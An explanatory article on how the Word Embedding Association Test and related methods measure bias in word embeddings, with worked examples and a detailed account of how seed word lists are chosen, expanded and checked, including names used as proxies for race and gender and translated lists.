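# Choosing and expanding the word lists used to test word embeddings for bias

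## How a bias test turns word lists into a score

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words. Programs learn them from large collections of text, and developers have built them into tools such as web search and CV parsing. People wrote the text, so the numbers reflect people's stereotypes as well as the words' ordinary meanings. In several widely used embeddings, for instance, science words lie closer to male words than arts words do.

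Researchers measure such patterns with short word lists, often eight words each. They might list science words, arts words, male words and female words, then compute a single score from the similarities between them. Changing the words changes the score, so anyone building the lists has to decide which words to start with, whether to add more automatically, and how to check the effect of the additions.

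### Words as vectors

An embedding gives each word a vector, an ordered list of usually a few hundred numbers. GloVe, the algorithm behind the best-known bias tests, starts by counting how often each word occurs near each other word. It then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of one word's vector and another word's "context" vector, plus a constant for each word, comes close to the logarithm of their count (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*). Words that occur near the same words end up with similar vectors, even if they seldom appear near each other.

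An embedding can pick up a stereotype that a simple count would miss. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" appears several times more often in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to state the gender they expect. Going by that count alone, *nurse* would be a male word, but in the embedding it is closer to *female* than to *male*.

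The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors x and y one multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² · √Σ yᵢ²)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their sum of products is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine is 24/(5×5), or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

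A single cosine means little on its own. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, drew 2,000 vectors at random from a GloVe embedding and found that the average cosine between them was 0.192, and in the language model GPT-2 the average was 0.997. A cosine of 0.2 between *physics* and *he* therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the cosine between *physics* and *she*.

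### From reaction times to word lists

The standard bias test for word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). It is modelled on a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), from *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998).

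A participant in the IAT sorts words with two keys, as fast as possible, in five steps. The participant first sorts flower names to one key and insect names to the other, then does the same with pleasant and unpleasant words. The third step alternates the two tasks, so flowers might share a key with pleasant words. In the fourth step, the participant relearns flowers and insects with the keys swapped, and in the fifth, does the combined task again with the new pairing. People respond faster when two categories they associate share a key, and the test measures this difference in speed. Greenwald and his co-authors called flowers and insects the target concepts and pleasantness the attribute.

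WEAT keeps this vocabulary but uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time. It compares two lists called target sets, such as science words and arts words, by measuring their similarity to two lists called attribute sets, such as male words and female words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), the first version of the WEAT paper, explains that the test uses lists because many words have several meanings, which makes comparisons of single words noisy, and a small "basket" of words reduces the noise.

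### The formulas

Call the target sets X and Y, which must be of equal size, and the attribute sets A and B. Every target word w first gets an association score, its mean similarity to one attribute set minus its mean similarity to the other:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If A holds male words and B female words, a positive score means that w is on average closer to the male words. The test statistic adds up the scores of each target set and takes the difference:

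S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) over all x in X − Σ s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size d, the number that most papers report, is the difference between the two mean scores in units of their spread:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

Last comes a p-value from a permutation test. One pools the target words, splits them into two halves of equal size in every possible way (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), and finds the share of splits whose test statistic beats the real one:

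p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)]

A small p-value means that a random division of the same words would rarely separate them so well. Implementers should follow the formula in the 2017 paper, which reshuffles the target words and leaves the attribute sets unchanged, even though the paper's text describes permuting the attribute words.

The published formulas do not specify every detail of the calculation. May and colleagues (2019), in the *Supplementary Materials for: On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, report what the original code did. It used the unbiased standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of words. To estimate p, it drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to their test statistics and calculated the probability from that curve. May and colleagues found that their own data did not always follow a normal curve, so they count splits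 directly, using all of them if there are at most 100,000 and a random sample otherwise. They also replace ">" with "≥" so that the observed split counts as one of the possible ones. Under the 100,000 limit, they can count every split for target sets of up to nine words each (48,620 splits), but must sample for sets of ten (184,756 splits).

### Eight scores, worked through

In an invented example, four science words have association scores of 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, and four arts words have scores of −0.03, −0.05, 0.00 and −0.04. A is the male set, so all four science words lean male, three of the arts words lean female, and one arts word leans neither way.

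The science words average 0.04 and the arts words −0.03, a difference of 0.07. The mean of all eight scores is 0.005, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.0126. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.0424. The effect size is 0.07 / 0.0424, or 1.65.

For the same eight words, dividing by eight instead of seven lowers the standard deviation to 0.0397 and raises d to 1.76. For two sets of 25 words, the same choice of divisor changes d by about one per cent.

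WEAT's d has a ceiling, so a score of 1.65 is less extreme than it would be for Cohen's d, the effect size common in psychology, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The standard deviation in WEAT's denominator covers both target sets together, so a wider gap between the sets also increases the denominator. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note in a footnote that d cannot exceed 2.0. That limit applies when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the full number of words; with the sample standard deviation and eight words, the limit is 1.87. If the gap were divided by the spread within each set, as is common for Cohen's d, the same scores would give 3.24.

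To find the p-value, the test compares the observed split with all 70 ways of dividing the eight words into two groups of four. The observed test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. No other split matches it, because every science score is higher than every arts score. The next highest statistic, 0.26, comes from swapping the science word at 0.01 with the arts word at 0.00. Counting the observed split, p is 1/70, or 0.014. The original formula uses a strict inequality, which would make p zero. However strong the bias, an exact test that counts the observed split cannot give a p-value below 1/70 for two four-word target sets, or below 1/20 for two three-word sets.

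Dividing all eight association scores by ten shrinks the gap to a trivial 0.007, and adding 0.10 to all eight makes every arts word lean male, but neither change affects p or d, which stays at 1.65. The effect size d measures how cleanly the two target sets separate. Only the association scores themselves show how large the gap is and which side of zero each set falls on.

### The ten original tests

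Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, pretrained on 840 billion words of web text. They repeated the tests on word2vec, another embedding, trained on Google News. The table gives each test's list sizes and effect sizes, along with the result of the matching IAT in people where there was one.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Words per target set | Words per attribute set | d in people | d in GloVe | d in word2vec |
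|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16 (18 in word2vec) | 25 | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
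| The same résumé names | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | 16 (18 in word2vec) | 8 | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
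| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

Caliskan and colleagues took every list from an earlier study, usually the experiment they wanted to replicate, which kept them from picking words that would favour their result. The science set, for example, is *science, technology, physics, chemistry, Einstein, NASA, experiment, astronomy*, and the arts set is *poetry, art, Shakespeare, dance, literature, novel, symphony, drama*. Psychologists had chosen such words for human readers. Greenwald and his co-authors took their pleasant and unpleasant words from published norms and many of their flowers, insects, instruments and weapons from published category lists. They then added more themselves, keeping words that they judged familiar to their participants and impossible to put in the wrong category.

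A name that students know may still be too rare in the training text to get a good vector. Of the 50 African American names in the original IAT, 18 were too rare in the GloVe text, so Caliskan and colleagues dropped them and deleted 18 European American names at random to keep the sets equal. Many names are rarer still in the much smaller Google News collection, and the three weakest word2vec results in the table all come from name lists. The effect in the test on young and old people's names disappeared with word2vec. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to noisier counts for infrequent words.

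The columns for people and embeddings are on different scales because the IAT's sample consists of people and WEAT's consists of words. The score of 1.81 for careers and families in GloVe, compared with 0.72 among about 39,000 participants, therefore does not show that web text is more biased than the people who took the test. List length also plays a different role in the two methods, since a list of five words is a small sample in WEAT but not in the IAT. Greenwald and his co-authors gave half their participants 5 words per category and the other half 25, and this did not change the results substantially. Of the procedural details they varied, only the order of the combined tasks did.

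Researchers still use the lists. FairNLP's *Dataset Card for Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)* offers them for download, and Ono and colleagues ran all ten tests on seven embedding models in 2026. Other researchers have adapted the method to contextual models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence, and to images, speech and video.

### A bias direction from base pairs

The other common method uses word lists to find a direction in the vector space. Bolukbasi and colleagues began with a base pair, two opposed words such as *she* and *he*. Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a vector pointing from *he* towards *she*. Projecting another word's vector onto this one measures how far that word leans either way. In their Google News embedding, the occupations furthest towards *she* included *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those furthest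 towards *he* included *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. The ranking correlated moderately, at 0.51, with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

They preferred *she* and *he* to *woman* and *man* because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses. *Man* can also mean humanity, serve as an exclamation, or be a verb, as in manning a station. To test how much the choice of pair matters, they asked crowdworkers for words that are female or male by definition and words that are so by stereotype, then checked how often each of ten pairs sorted them correctly. Accuracy with *she* and *he* was 92 per cent for the definitional words and 89 per cent for the stereotypical ones. It was 75 and 87 per cent with *Mary* and *John*, and 84 and 75 per cent with *female* and *male*.

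Since no single pair is reliable, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the ten. They computed the ten difference vectors and extracted the first principal component, the one direction that accounts for more of the variation among them than any other. Calling this gender direction g, they measured the bias of a whole embedding over a list N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) · Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all w in N

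Here |N| is the number of words on the list, and the exponent c sets the strictness. The formula is a plain average when c = 1, while any nonzero lean counts in full when c = 0. The result was 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cosine, *nurse* and *skipper* both raise the score, whereas in WEAT opposite leanings within one target set cancel.

The two methods are more similar than they look. If every vector has length one, then cos(w, he) − cos(w, she) equals the dot product of w with the difference vector *he* − *she*. So an association score with one word in each attribute set is the projection onto a base pair, up to a scaling factor. With longer sets, the same algebra holds for the average of the A vectors minus the average of the B vectors, so WEAT also measures along a direction, and each attribute word shifts that direction a little.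 In practice, the methods differ in the word lists they need. Base pairs require words that match one to one, and gender has many of these. Attribute sets don't require matching, so they also work for pleasant and unpleasant words, which don't form such pairs.

### The test on 2026 models

WEAT is still used on current models, with whole texts in place of target words. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, used job postings as the target sets in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. One set had 20 "agentic" postings, full of words such as *competitive* and *decisive*, and the other had 20 "communal" postings, with words such as *collaborative* and *supportive*. The attribute sets were the eight male and eight female words from the 2017 paper, and the vectors came from two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding.

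The agentic postings were more strongly associated with the male words in every comparison, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. For the job titles, d was 1.42 in Gemma-embedding and 1.45 in Qwen3-embedding, and p was 0.0005 in both models, the lowest value that 2,000 random reshuffles can give. For the full descriptions, d was 1.01 in Gemma-embedding.

The way the postings were written probably raised d. Kitahara and Yamaguchi drafted them with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then edited them against published word lists so that no posting mixed the two vocabularies. Real advertisements separate the vocabularies less strictly and would likely overlap more, which lowers d. The titles also differ in occupation as well as tone, with *Senior Sales Strategist* on one side and *Patient Care Coordinator* on the other.

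Kitahara and Yamaguchi also gave the postings to six chat models acting as recruiters. On a ten-point scale, the models recommended agentic jobs to women less strongly than communal ones (6.72 against 7.53), with no significant difference for men. The difference for women disappeared when the models saw only the job titles, although in Gemma-embedding the titles had a higher d than the postings. The chat models and the embedding models are different systems, so Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the WEAT result indirect evidence. They also infer from d that the communal postings must lie closer to the female words than to the male ones, but this does not follow. If 0.10 is added to all eight scores in the worked example, d stays the same while both target sets lean male.

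## Choosing the first words

Seed words are the words on a list before any program adds to it. Every later step starts from them, so a badly chosen seed word can also bring in bad neighbours when someone expands the list. Choosing them involves defining the concept, picking a source, drafting the list, and removing words that don't fit the definition.

The definition has to be strict enough to exclude some related words. In 2016, Fast, Chen and Bernstein included a list of 41 words for domestic work in Empath, a text-analysis tool. It contains *laundry*, *scrub* and *vacuum*, but also *mom*, *mum*, *nanny* and *housekeeper*. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, give it as an example of an imprecise definition. If a test compares this list with male and female words, *mom* makes domestic work look more female just because mothers are women. Defining domestic work as "tasks that keep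 a household running, not the people who do them" would exclude the four words for people, as well as *morning*, *job* and *family*, which are also on the list.

A definition should also state whether a word belongs by meaning or by stereotype. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues kept two sets of female words, one with words such as *lady*, *nun* and *waitress*, and the other with stereotypically female occupations such as *nanny*, *nurse* and *receptionist*. A researcher who used the occupations as the female attribute set to test whether an embedding associates care work with women would be assuming the association the test is meant to detect.

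### Seven sources

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and, where they could, worked out how the researchers had found the words. They distinguished seven sources.

| Source | Papers (of 18) | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus under study, for example its most frequent identity terms | 7 | The words are frequent in the text that matters | Unwanted words get in unless someone cleans the list |
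| Earlier papers on bias | 7 | Other researchers have tried the words on many datasets | Frequency and meaning may differ in the new text |
| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | The words come from earlier validated work, and results can be compared with those for people | A famous source can discourage checking |
| Selection by hand, usually after close reading | 5 | Few wrong words | The authors' own biases shape the list |
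| Dictionaries, sentiment lexicons and similar resources | 3 | Their makers have already checked them | The check may not hold for a new kind of text |
| Crowdworkers | 2 | The words reflect current associations | It is hard to control who takes part, and popular stereotypes get in |
| Population records, such as a census | 2 | They show which names and occupations are common in a group | They are mostly American and use crude categories |

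The counts add up to 32 because many papers combined sources. They are also approximate, because Antoniak and Mimno count two papers under population records but name three in their discussion.

Researchers who reuse a word list may not realize how old and how local it is. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, trace the lists for WEAT's first two tests. The pleasant and unpleasant words come from a 1986 study in which college students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. The flowers, insects, instruments and weapons come from a 1969 study in which students in Maryland and Illinois had 30 seconds to write down as many members of each category as they could.

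The best source of words depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher comparing an embedding with a psychological experiment should reuse the experiment's words, as Caliskan and colleagues did, because changing them would spoil the comparison. For a study of one newspaper or one genre of book reviews, there is more reason to draw words from the text itself and then remove the unsuitable ones by hand.

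### What makes a word representative

A representative word belongs clearly to its category, has one main sense, is common in the corpus, and does not also suggest the contrasting category. Published lists have included words that fail each of these criteria.

The "Asian" list that Manzini and colleagues used in 2019 has six entries but only three different words: *asian* three times, *asia* twice and *china* once. When the entries are averaged, *asian* therefore gets half the weight. Their "Caucasian" list includes *america* twice, although millions of Asian Americans live in America. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) contains a simple slip in its matching lists of man words and woman words. Where the first list has *males*, the second has *femen*, the name of a feminist group founded in Ukraine.

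Ambiguity causes more problems in an embedding than in an experiment with people. Greenwald and his co-authors chose words that their participants would not misclassify, and those participants knew they were sorting weapons when they saw *tank* or *club*. A word embedding has one vector per spelling, so the vector for *tank* mixes its uses for armoured vehicles and water tanks. Capital letters matter for the same reason. *Bill* is one of the eight male names in WEAT's career test, and the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used include separate entries for *Bill* and *bill*. Many researchers convert all words to lower case first, which gives the name the same vector as the noun for an invoice or a draft law.

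To remove names such as *Will*, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues averaged the vectors of all their names and dropped the fifth that lay furthest from this average. The method needs no judgement about individual words, but it may also drop names that are unusual for other reasons, such as those of a small minority. Because the embedding had no vectors for phrases, the researchers replaced occupations such as *chemical engineer* with a broader single word, in this case *engineer*, and left out occupations that had no such word.

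A word also has to be common in the text used to train the embedding, because rare words get unreliable vectors (the next section covers the experiments on frequency). Garg and colleagues studied text from the whole twentieth century, so they needed words that were common in every decade. For one comparison, they started with 300 adjectives that people had rated for gender stereotypes and discarded 70 that were too rare in the historical text.

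The last requirement is the easiest to miss, because a word that breaks it often fits its category well. When Garg and colleagues ranked occupations by their closeness to white surnames, *smith* came first because Smith is a common white surname. They left it out of their regressions, along with *conductor*, which can mean a musician or a railway worker. They also left *fireman* and *mailman* off their list of neutral occupations because both words specify a gender. WEAT's science list includes *Einstein* and its arts list includes *Shakespeare*, so a test that compares these lists with *he* and *she* includes a man's name in each. The effects of the two names may roughly cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

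WEAT's list of 25 unpleasant words includes *cancer*. Antoniak and Mimno warn that in some collections the word may occur more often in text about certain groups, which would then look disliked even though the text only linked them to illness. The list, which Caliskan and colleagues used to compare the names of Black and white Americans, also includes *jail* and *poverty*. If newspapers often report on poverty in Black neighbourhoods, names common there can move closer to *poverty* even if none of the reporting is hostile. The list measures association with hardship as well as dislike, so whether this result is a bias depends on how bias is defined.

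In the original test on résumé names, the effect size d was lower in both embeddings with the eight-word lists than with the longer ones. The eight unpleasant words include *agony*, *nasty* and *awful* but not *jail*, *poverty* or *cancer*, which are in the longer list. The lists also differ in length and in most of their other words, so the drop can't be attributed to those three.

Empath's list for ugliness contains *fat*, *chubby*, *wrinkled* and *bald*. Crowdworkers checked which words belonged in Empath's lists, but these words remained. A study that used this list to examine how novels describe old women would count every use of *wrinkled* as a mention of ugliness. Antoniak and Mimno accept that a researcher may include such words to capture a particular stereotype, but say the decision should be conscious.

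### Names as stand-ins for race and gender

Race is hard to capture with ordinary words because *black* and *white* mainly refer to colours, and writers often don't mention a person's race. They do usually give the person's name, so many lists for race, and some for gender, consist of names. Names can also affect how people are treated. In the study from which WEAT took its résumé names, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the name. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview.

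Embeddings contain the information about race and gender that lists of names rely on. *What's in a Name?* (2019) grouped the name vectors of people in a set of biographies into 12 clusters by similarity alone. Six clusters contained mostly white names, three contained mostly non-white names, and a few were clearly male or female. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested 50 names used by both men and women, such as *Kelly* and *Jesse*. A name's association with women in GloVe had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of people with that name who were women in the 1990 US census.

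Surnames fail to distinguish white from Black Americans, the comparison that American researchers most often want to make. Garg and colleagues built lists of 20 surnames per group from population data. For each group, they took the 50 surnames with the highest share of bearers in that group, considering only the 5,000 most common surnames, and added the 50 with the most bearers in the group. They kept the 20 of these that occurred most often in their historical text. The method gave usable lists for Asian and Hispanic Americans, but the lists for white and Black Americans shared 19 of their 20 names. Only *Nelson* was unique to the white list and *Howard* to the Black one, and most people with the names on either list were white. Garg and colleagues therefore left Black Americans out of their analysis.

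Anyone who used the two lists anyway might not notice the problem from the effect size. With the Black surnames as attribute set A and the white ones as B, the 19 shared names cancel, and the association score of any word w becomes

s(w, A, B) = [cos(w, *howard*) − cos(w, *nelson*)] / 20

Since d does not change when all scores shrink by the same factor, it could be as large as in any other test, even though it would compare one surname with another and have almost nothing to do with race. Antoniak and Mimno ran a check that does reveal the problem. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that separates two lists and measured the distance between the lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. WEAT's career and family words scored 0.93, and the two surname lists scored 0.05. The "Asian" and "Chinese" surname lists from the same project, which share 15 names, scored 0.11.

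The same difficulty arises for other groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) took 25 surnames for each of four groups from census figures, but had to get Native American surnames from a baby-name website because the most common ones overlapped heavily with those of other groups.

First names distinguish Black from white Americans better than surnames do. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for common names that mostly belong to one group. They could require at least 80 per cent of a first name's bearers to be Black. For surnames, they used a threshold of 90 per cent for white names but had to lower it to 45 per cent for Black names, so a surname could count as distinctively Black even if most of its bearers were not Black.

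People infer other traits from a name that clearly indicates race. Crabtree and colleagues asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names and collected more than 44,000 judgements. Respondents thought that people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with white names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. If a test finds Black names closer to unpleasant words, part of the result may therefore reflect associations with class. Researchers can address this by choosing names that match on these other traits, and Crabtree and colleagues published their ratings for that purpose.

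Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six language models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 answers. The models preferred names that were older, more popular, whiter and less stereotypically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. The study tested chatbots' choices, so this order may not hold for word embeddings. Still, it shows how easily a difference in gender or age between two name lists could be mistaken for a difference in race.

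WEAT's own race test may have this fault. The original IAT used 25 male and 25 female African American names. Caliskan and colleagues removed the rare ones, which left 19 male and 13 female names. They deleted names from the European American list at random, without matching the two lists by gender.

A name's associations also depend on place and time. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that parents give *Andrea* and *Nicola* to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, that *Kevin* suggests a lower social class in Germany, and that South Indian names often indicate caste. Many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) acknowledges that lists taken from birth records use the sex assigned at birth, so they don't help in studying names that people chose for themselves, or bias against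 transgender and non-binary people.

Names also indicate race much more reliably for some groups than for others. Gautam and colleagues cite a study that used software to infer the race of nearly 20,000 social science authors from their names, then compared the results with the race each author reported. The software was wrong for 55 to 75 per cent of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, and for less than 10 per cent of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. A list of distinctive names leaves out most members of some groups, because their names are not distinctive.

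Gautam and colleagues distinguish between studying names and studying people. They accept research on what a model associates with *Marius*, but they reject conclusions about the identity of real people called Marius unless someone has asked them. By this standard, WEAT is acceptable if its users limit their claims to the names tested. A high score shows that these names lie closer to unpleasant words. Concluding that the embedding is biased against Black people requires a separate argument that the names represent them.

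### Lists for another language

A researcher who works in another language can translate the English lists or build new ones. Translation is quicker and keeps the tests comparable. In *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019), Lauscher and Glavaš created XWEAT by translating the WEAT lists into several languages to compare biases across them.

Even a correct translation can make a word list less suitable for a test. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño found that in the Spanish version, *blade*, from the list of weapons, was translated as *hoja*, which also means a sheet of paper. *Fiddle* and *violin* both became *violín*, leaving the list of instruments one word short. Some translations had no vector. In the Arabic version of the test on flowers and insects, 14 words were missing from several of the embeddings they examined.

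Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, translated the English lists into Dutch and then adjusted them. They removed *zij* (*she*) from the female words because it also means *they*. Elsewhere in the study, they needed a base pair like *she* and *he*, and chose *vrouw* and *man* after trying several candidates. For the test on careers and families, they kept the English names, such as *John* and *Amy*. For the version of that test that uses whole sentences, they added an alternative list of popular Dutch names from the agency that administers Dutch social insurance.

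Translating the English tests does not add concepts they lack. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) used WEAT to check a large collection of machine-written text in ten Indian languages. They trained embeddings on the text and compiled their own target and attribute sets by hand, with 18 to 20 words per language for gender, race, religion, regional or linguistic identity, and caste, which is not in any of the ten original tests. Such lists depend heavily on their compilers, who decide both which stereotypes are typical and which words express them.

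España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño compared the two approaches. They asked volunteers to write lists in their own languages, with 25 words each for flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things. The words only had to be common in the volunteer's culture. The task was hard, and 5 of the 14 people in a pilot study did not finish. The main study produced 112 sets of lists in 26 languages. After discarding nine faulty sets, the researchers used 82 sets in nine languages, ranging from one in Arabic to 24 each in Italian and German. They then ran both tests, flowers against insects and instruments against weapons, on 16 embedding models.

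Translated lists generally gave larger effects than the local lists written by volunteers, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the translated lists' scores always fell within the local lists' range of uncertainty. Lists written by speakers of the same language gave very different results. In one embedding trained on web text, three of the five American English lists gave results compatible with no difference between flowers and insects. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño conclude that a single list, translated or original, cannot represent a language.

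They also found that effect sizes varied less between languages with the local lists, and took this to suggest that averaging several lists gets closer to a universal value. But each language had only one translated list, while the local result was the median of up to 24 lists, and a median of many lists varies less than a single list wherever the words come from. The finding therefore supports using several lists more strongly than it supports using local ones. The better argument for local lists is the faults in individual translated words, such as *hoja* and *zij*, which a native speaker can spot before running any test.

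## How far the score moves when the words change

Two researchers can agree on a definition and a source and still write different lists. In the worked example, four science words had association scores of 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, and four arts words had scores of −0.03, −0.05, 0.00 and −0.04. The result was d = 1.65 with p = 1/70, or 0.014. If a researcher replaces the science word that scored 0.01 with another reasonable one that scores −0.06, the gap between the two means shrinks from 0.07 to 0.0525. The standard deviation grows from 0.0424 to 0.0481, because the new word's score is far from the other three. Both changes lower d, to 1.09. Four other splits of the eight words now separate them better than the real one does, so p rises to 5/70, or 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

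The researcher now has five candidate science words and can make a list from any four of them. The table gives the score for each list, with the arts words unchanged.

| Scores of the four science words | Gap between means | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.0700 | 1.65 | 0.014 |
| 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, −0.06 | 0.0525 | 1.09 | 0.071 |
| 0.06, 0.05, 0.01, −0.06 | 0.0450 | 0.99 | 0.114 |
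| 0.06, 0.04, 0.01, −0.06 | 0.0425 | 0.98 | 0.114 |
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.01, −0.06 | 0.0400 | 0.97 | 0.114 |

Only one of the five lists gives a significant result, and a researcher who started with that list would have had no warning that the other four do not. The permutation test only reshuffles the eight chosen words, so a word that was never on the list cannot affect p. The attribute words also stay fixed, although replacing one of them would change all eight association scores. A p-value of 0.014 therefore does not mean that another list of science words would give a similar result. Antoniak and Mimno make the same criticism of permutation tests in bias research, and add that researchers rarely compare distinct seed sets.

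### Six lists for women

To see how much published lists differ in practice, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers write more negatively about women in one genre of books than in another. They used 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romance novels and 136,000 of history and biography. For each genre, they trained 20 embeddings on random resamples of the reviews using skip-gram, a word2vec algorithm that learns vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. They then measured how similar each of six published lists of female words was to the average vector of WEAT's unpleasant words.

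In the romance reviews, the six lists gave consistent results. In the history and biography reviews, the results varied widely, so the scholar would find a large difference between the genres with some lists and no clear difference with others. The results also varied by list in the pretrained Google News embedding, so the small size of the review collections can't fully explain the variation.

Part of the spread comes from lists that differ in meaning. WEAT's eight female words and the ten that Bolukbasi and colleagues used share six words, among them *she*, *woman* and *daughter*. One of the two lists from Zhao and colleagues contains *widow*, *witch* and *nun* instead, and the other consists of stereotyped occupations. A history book probably mentions widows near words for death, whatever its author thinks of women. All six lists are labelled "female", so a scholar who picks one by its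 label may measure attitudes to widows or nurses rather than to women in general.

### Similar lists and shuffled pairs

Published lists differ in many ways, including how common their words are and what parts of speech they contain. To hold those two properties constant, Antoniak and Mimno also generated artificial lists. They picked a word at random, added its four nearest neighbours, and compared the resulting five-word lists in pairs. For each pair, they measured the lists' similarity as the cosine between their average vectors. They also calculated the share of variation among the difference vectors that the first principal component explained.

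The more alike the two lists were, the less variance the first component explained. For nouns in a collection of Wikipedia articles, the correlation was −0.67. When two lists are far apart, every difference vector contains the same large step from one list to the other, and the first component mostly captures that step. As the lists get closer, the step shrinks and the peculiarities of individual words account for more of the variance. For instance, two artificial lists that both consisted mainly of food words were hard to separate.

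The correlation shows that the direction used to measure bias is less well defined when the two word lists are similar. This matters because many studies compare groups whose words occur in similar contexts. Lists of Black and white names were more alike than lists of words for Black and white social roles, and the first component explained less of the variance for the names. Explained variance is not a bias score, so the correlation doesn't show that similar lists overstate or understate bias.

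The pairing of the words also matters, but only for methods that use base pairs. WEAT averages each attribute set, so the order of the words has no effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtract one word in each pair from the other, so their result depends on which words are paired. The vectors *she* − *he* and *woman* − *man* both contain the gender difference. Swapping the partners gives *she* − *man*, which also contains the difference between a pronoun and a noun.

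Antoniak and Mimno tested the effect of changing how words are paired, using *New York Times* articles from spring 2016. With the original ten gender pairs, one component dominated. Words at one end included *herself*, *her* and *she*, and words at the other included *himself*, *his* and *baseball*. When they shuffled the same 20 words into new pairs, no component dominated, and *mother*, *father*, *son* and *aunt* were all at the same end. For pairs about social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*, the shuffled version explained more variance than the intuitive one. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

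Antoniak and Mimno did not publish their code, so van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* rewrote all of it from the description, with help from Antoniak by email. They confirmed that the six female lists give very different results and that shuffled pairs can spoil the gender direction. In their shuffled test, *she* and *his* ended up next to each other.

The link between similarity and explained variance appeared again in the Wikipedia articles and the *New York Times*, but it was almost absent or slightly reversed in the two Goodreads collections. Coherence, the measure of rank distance on which the Black and white surname lists had scored only 0.05 out of 1, fell as similarity rose in all four collections. A researcher can therefore expect similar lists to be hard to tell apart, but can't predict how hard in a new corpus.

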